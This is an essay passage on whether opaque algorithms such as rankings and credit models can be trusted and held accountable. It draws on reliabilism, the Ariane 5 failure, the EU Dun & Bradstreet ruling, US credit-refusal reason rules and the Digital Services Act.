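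Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think people can be justified in trusting an opaque process. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018) they start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People don't need to understand how the process works, but they do need grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four: checks that the program computes what it should and that its results match observations; tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change slightly; a history of successes and failures; and expert judgement.

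Google has evidence of each kind for its rankings, from its raters, its live experiments, two decades of launches and the engineers who review them. Reliabilism therefore offers a respectable defence of using DeepRank without being able to interpret it. A regulator can also ask for such evidence, because a company that says "we don't know how it works, but it does" must have records showing that it works.

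The defence is weaker for rankings than for simulations, though. A weather simulation usually contains equations that physicists have tested separately, so its track record isn't the only evidence of its reliability. Observers can also check its forecasts against the actual weather, whereas nobody has the correct ranking to compare with Google's.

### When conditions change

A process is reliable only under certain conditions. Say a classifier is right about 99% of ordinary messages and 60% of messages of some new kind. While the new kind makes up 1% of the total, overall accuracy is

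$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.60 \approx 0.986$$

If its share grows to 30%, accuracy becomes

$$0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.60 \approx 0.873$$

The program has not changed, and its excellent record was accurate. An engineer who knew which features the classifier relied on might have predicted that the new messages would fool it. With only the record, an engineer has to wait for errors to occur and rely on somebody still sampling the classifier's decisions to catch them.

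Code that engineers can understand can fail too. Thirty-seven seconds after the first Ariane 5 rocket took off in June 1996, a software routine tried to store a number in a space too small for it, and the software crashed. The backup was running the same software and failed as well. The rocket swerved off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million, as Kroll recounts. The routine, which wasn't needed after lift-off, came from Ariane 4, where it had worked because that rocket never built up enough sideways speed to produce such a large number.

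Anybody could have read the faulty line of code, but the engineers relied on its good record on an earlier rocket that flew differently. The inquiry found that the decision to leave the routine running "was not analysed or fully understood". Kroll's second and third premises cover what was missing. The design documents should have stated the assumption about speed, and a test with Ariane 5's real flight path would have exposed it.

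The problem is worse for search engines and feeds than for weather forecasts, because people deliberately change the conditions. Spammers, for example, study a filter to find the messages on which it fails. A ranking's record of success can therefore be a reason to expect an attack. A company that relies on such a record needs to keep it up to date and decide in advance what drop in performance would make it withdraw the system.

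### Are people any easier to explain?

Anupam Chander, who wanted auditors to look at results, thought human minds were at least as opaque as algorithms. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues developed the comparison in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge explains her decision in everyday terms, without having to describe what happened in her brain, and a court of appeal considers whether her reasons are good.

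The reasons people give for their actions may not be the true causes. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about quality, and when the researchers suggested that position had played a part, virtually all of them denied it. Google's engineers, by contrast, can measure how a search result's position affects clicks.

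Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified. Scale is one good reason for it, apart from their philosophical argument. If a loan officer who handles 1,000 applications a year is prejudiced against people who live above shops, an applicant can try another branch, but a model that handles ten million would apply the same prejudice at every branch. People also know roughly what mistakes other people make. A supervisor will know to check whether a tired official has overlooked a page, but few supervisors would guess that a new make of camera might cause a model to make errors.

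In one respect, a model is easier to test than a loan officer. An auditor can give the model two applications that differ only in the address. A loan officer would remember the first application, and might behave better if they knew about the test.

Comparing an opaque model to a human mind doesn't help a company avoid responsibility. Banks have never been able to read their loan officers' minds, yet courts hold employers liable for much of what their staff do at work. It is hard to see why a bank should be excused because it can't explain its model.

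### Who is to blame, and who pays?

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides responsibility for harm caused by an AI system into two questions: who is to blame, and who has to compensate the victims. It argues that these questions require different information and that answering one does not answer the other.

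In a hypothetical case, the post office changes the postcodes in one town, and a lender's model, which has never seen the new ones, starts to refuse good applicants there. To decide whether the lender is to blame, a court would want to know whether anyone at the lender had heard about the change, whether the lender tracked refusals by area, and what it did when people complained. To decide on compensation, the court would instead want to know which applicants would otherwise have got a loan and what they lost by being refused. The lender can find out which applicants would have got a loan by rerunning the applications with the old postcodes.

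A lender that took every reasonable precaution might deserve no blame and still owe the applicants money. A lender that launched an untested model and harmed nobody, by luck, would deserve blame but owe nothing. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) traces a similar point to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who held that people can be accountable for things they weren't responsible for, such as the acts of a subordinate, a pet or a machine they own.

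In the postcode case, neither question requires anyone to read the model's weights. Opacity matters more for blame than for compensation, because a lender may argue that no reasonable inspection would have found the flaw. That defence depends on whether it was reasonable to use such a model. Cynthia Rudin found that a short list of readable rules predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. If similar rules would have predicted defaults as well as the lender's model, the lender put applicants at risk by choosing a model it could not read.

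Blame can also be hard to place inside a company. No individual engineer took the blame for the Ariane 5 failure, because programmers, designers, testers and managers had each looked only at their own part. But the European Space Agency was answerable for the rocket, and it changed how its engineers worked. Outsiders can hold the organisation to account and leave it to sort out individual responsibility internally.

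Compensation is the harder question for search. If a site falls from 1,000 visitors a day to 300 after an update, and a fair ranking would have given it 600, the error has lost its owner 300 visitors a day. But nobody can establish the 600, because there is no agreed standard for a fair ranking. Google also couldn't pay everyone who loses visitors, since one site can't move up without another moving down. A complete explanation of DeepRank would solve neither problem. Lechterman makes the general point that we can use accountability to check whether somebody has met a standard, but not to set the standard. Where the law does set one, such as a ban on favouring one's own service, courts have been able to apply it.

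### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Legislators and courts have acted on this question even though philosophers still disagree about it. The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had used an automated assessment to judge that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

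According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and refused to add to what it had already told her. It had said that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. That explanation must have been incomplete, because the phone company had turned her down. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the firm still gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

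A Vienna court then appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. But in February 2025 the EU court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow it. The company has to give this explanation even if the calculation is complex.

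The judges suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose CK scored 48 and needed 50. The company could run its model again and report that she would have scored 49 with one more year at her address and 52 with three more. It can do this for any model it can run, including one whose weights nobody understands. To follow the suggestion, the company needs to understand how the model behaves, but only for data close to that person's.

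As with Person X and the five equal signals, several reasons may be equally true, and the ruling doesn't specify which of them a company should give. The judges wanted CK to understand which of her data the firm had used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's official press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is much harder to explain for a neural network than which data it used.

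The ruling also requires a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret to show the material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU court found that an Austrian rule generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR, so Dun & Bradstreet can no longer withhold an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret.

However, the right covers only decisions about a person that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone credit can qualify, but placing their website on page four of the search results rarely will.

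### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to state the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, applies this requirement even when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods is therefore not a cognizable defense". A lender may not use an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

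The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The act and the duty to give reasons remain, because the circular only interpreted that duty. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB rescinds dozens of regulatory guidance documents in major regulatory shift* (2025) reports the bureau's position that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights. A lender could now use complexity as a defence without contradicting its regulator's published view, but it would still have to show that the defence is consistent with the wording of the rule.

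CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a letter may give "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

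One method the interpretation accepts is to compare the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed. With invented numbers:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Payment history | 20 | 29 | 9 |
| Age of car | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 90 | 25 |

The lender would name length of residence and payment history. It can identify these because a traditional scorecard gives each factor its own points, much like Google's hand-crafted signals. A neural network in which factors interact doesn't assign separate points to each one. A lender can use a tool such as SHAP to calculate each factor's share of the score, but those shares can be a poor guide to what would have changed the decision. The CFPB warned in a footnote that lenders must be able to check such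 approximations, and that this may be impossible with some models.

So the American rule requires a lender to understand its system well enough to identify what drove the score behind every refusal. In that respect it is more demanding than the European suggestion, but it is less demanding in another because the applicant may never learn what to change.

States enforce the duty too. Two months after the bureau withdrew its circular, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a lender that had used AI models to assess borrowers (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). In the settlement document, the office alleges that Earnest breached the federal act by sending inaccurate and unspecific refusal notices. It also alleges that one of the model's inputs, the loan default rate of a college's former students, led to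 unequal outcomes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) notes that Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid uncertainty, so no court tested them.

In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, a federal lending rule, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes to the rule, which took effect on 21 July. None of them is to the duty to give reasons.

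Federal lending rules now require individual explanations but no longer require an examination of the system's results, which is close to the opposite of what Kroll and Chander recommended. Both wanted people to examine results, and Kroll warned that a right to individual explanations does not address whether whole groups are treated fairly. A thousand refused applicants may each get a letter that truthfully gives "length of residence" as the reason. Even if the lender's model is perfectly readable, none of them can tell from the letter that this factor mostly excludes recent immigrants.

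Colorado's requirements are more modest. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. A bank can do this without understanding how its model works, but it needs to know where its data comes from and where it goes, which Facebook's engineers could not easily work out in 2022. If the data includes somebody else's unpaid debt, the applicant can get it removed, whatever weight the model gave it.

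Supervisors also need to check that companies meet their duties. In November 2026 Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher rules, complained that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, doesn't deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)). If supervisors don't compare refusal letters with what the models did, banks have less reason to make the letters accurate.

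### The main parameters

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a lower requirement for feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. A 2019 EU regulation placed a similar duty on search engines, which had to publish the main parameters of their rankings and the relative importance of each.

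This requires a company to understand its system's design. X could meet much of the requirement by stating that its system predicts whether a user will like, reply to or share a post, and that it gives replies more weight than likes because the company wants conversation. Engineers chose those weights, so somebody at X can give the reasons for them. Nobody would have to explain why the model gave one user a 4% chance of liking one post. If a platform used a single model to produce the entire ranking, with no separate weights, its engineers would have to measure the relative importance of the model's inputs instead, for instance by withholding a user's past replies and counting how many posts changed places.

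A platform can comply by writing a few sentences that would not let any user predict tomorrow's feed. Article 38 of the act also obliges the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Users who distrust the personalised ranking can therefore switch it off without understanding it, though the experiment on X suggests that they will keep following the accounts it led them to.

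A platform has to explain an individual decision only when it is enforcing its rules. If it demotes a post as illegal or as a breach of its terms, Article 17 entitles the author to a specific statement of reasons. The platform does not have to give a reason when it ranks the same post lower because a model predicts few replies, even if the post loses just as many readers.
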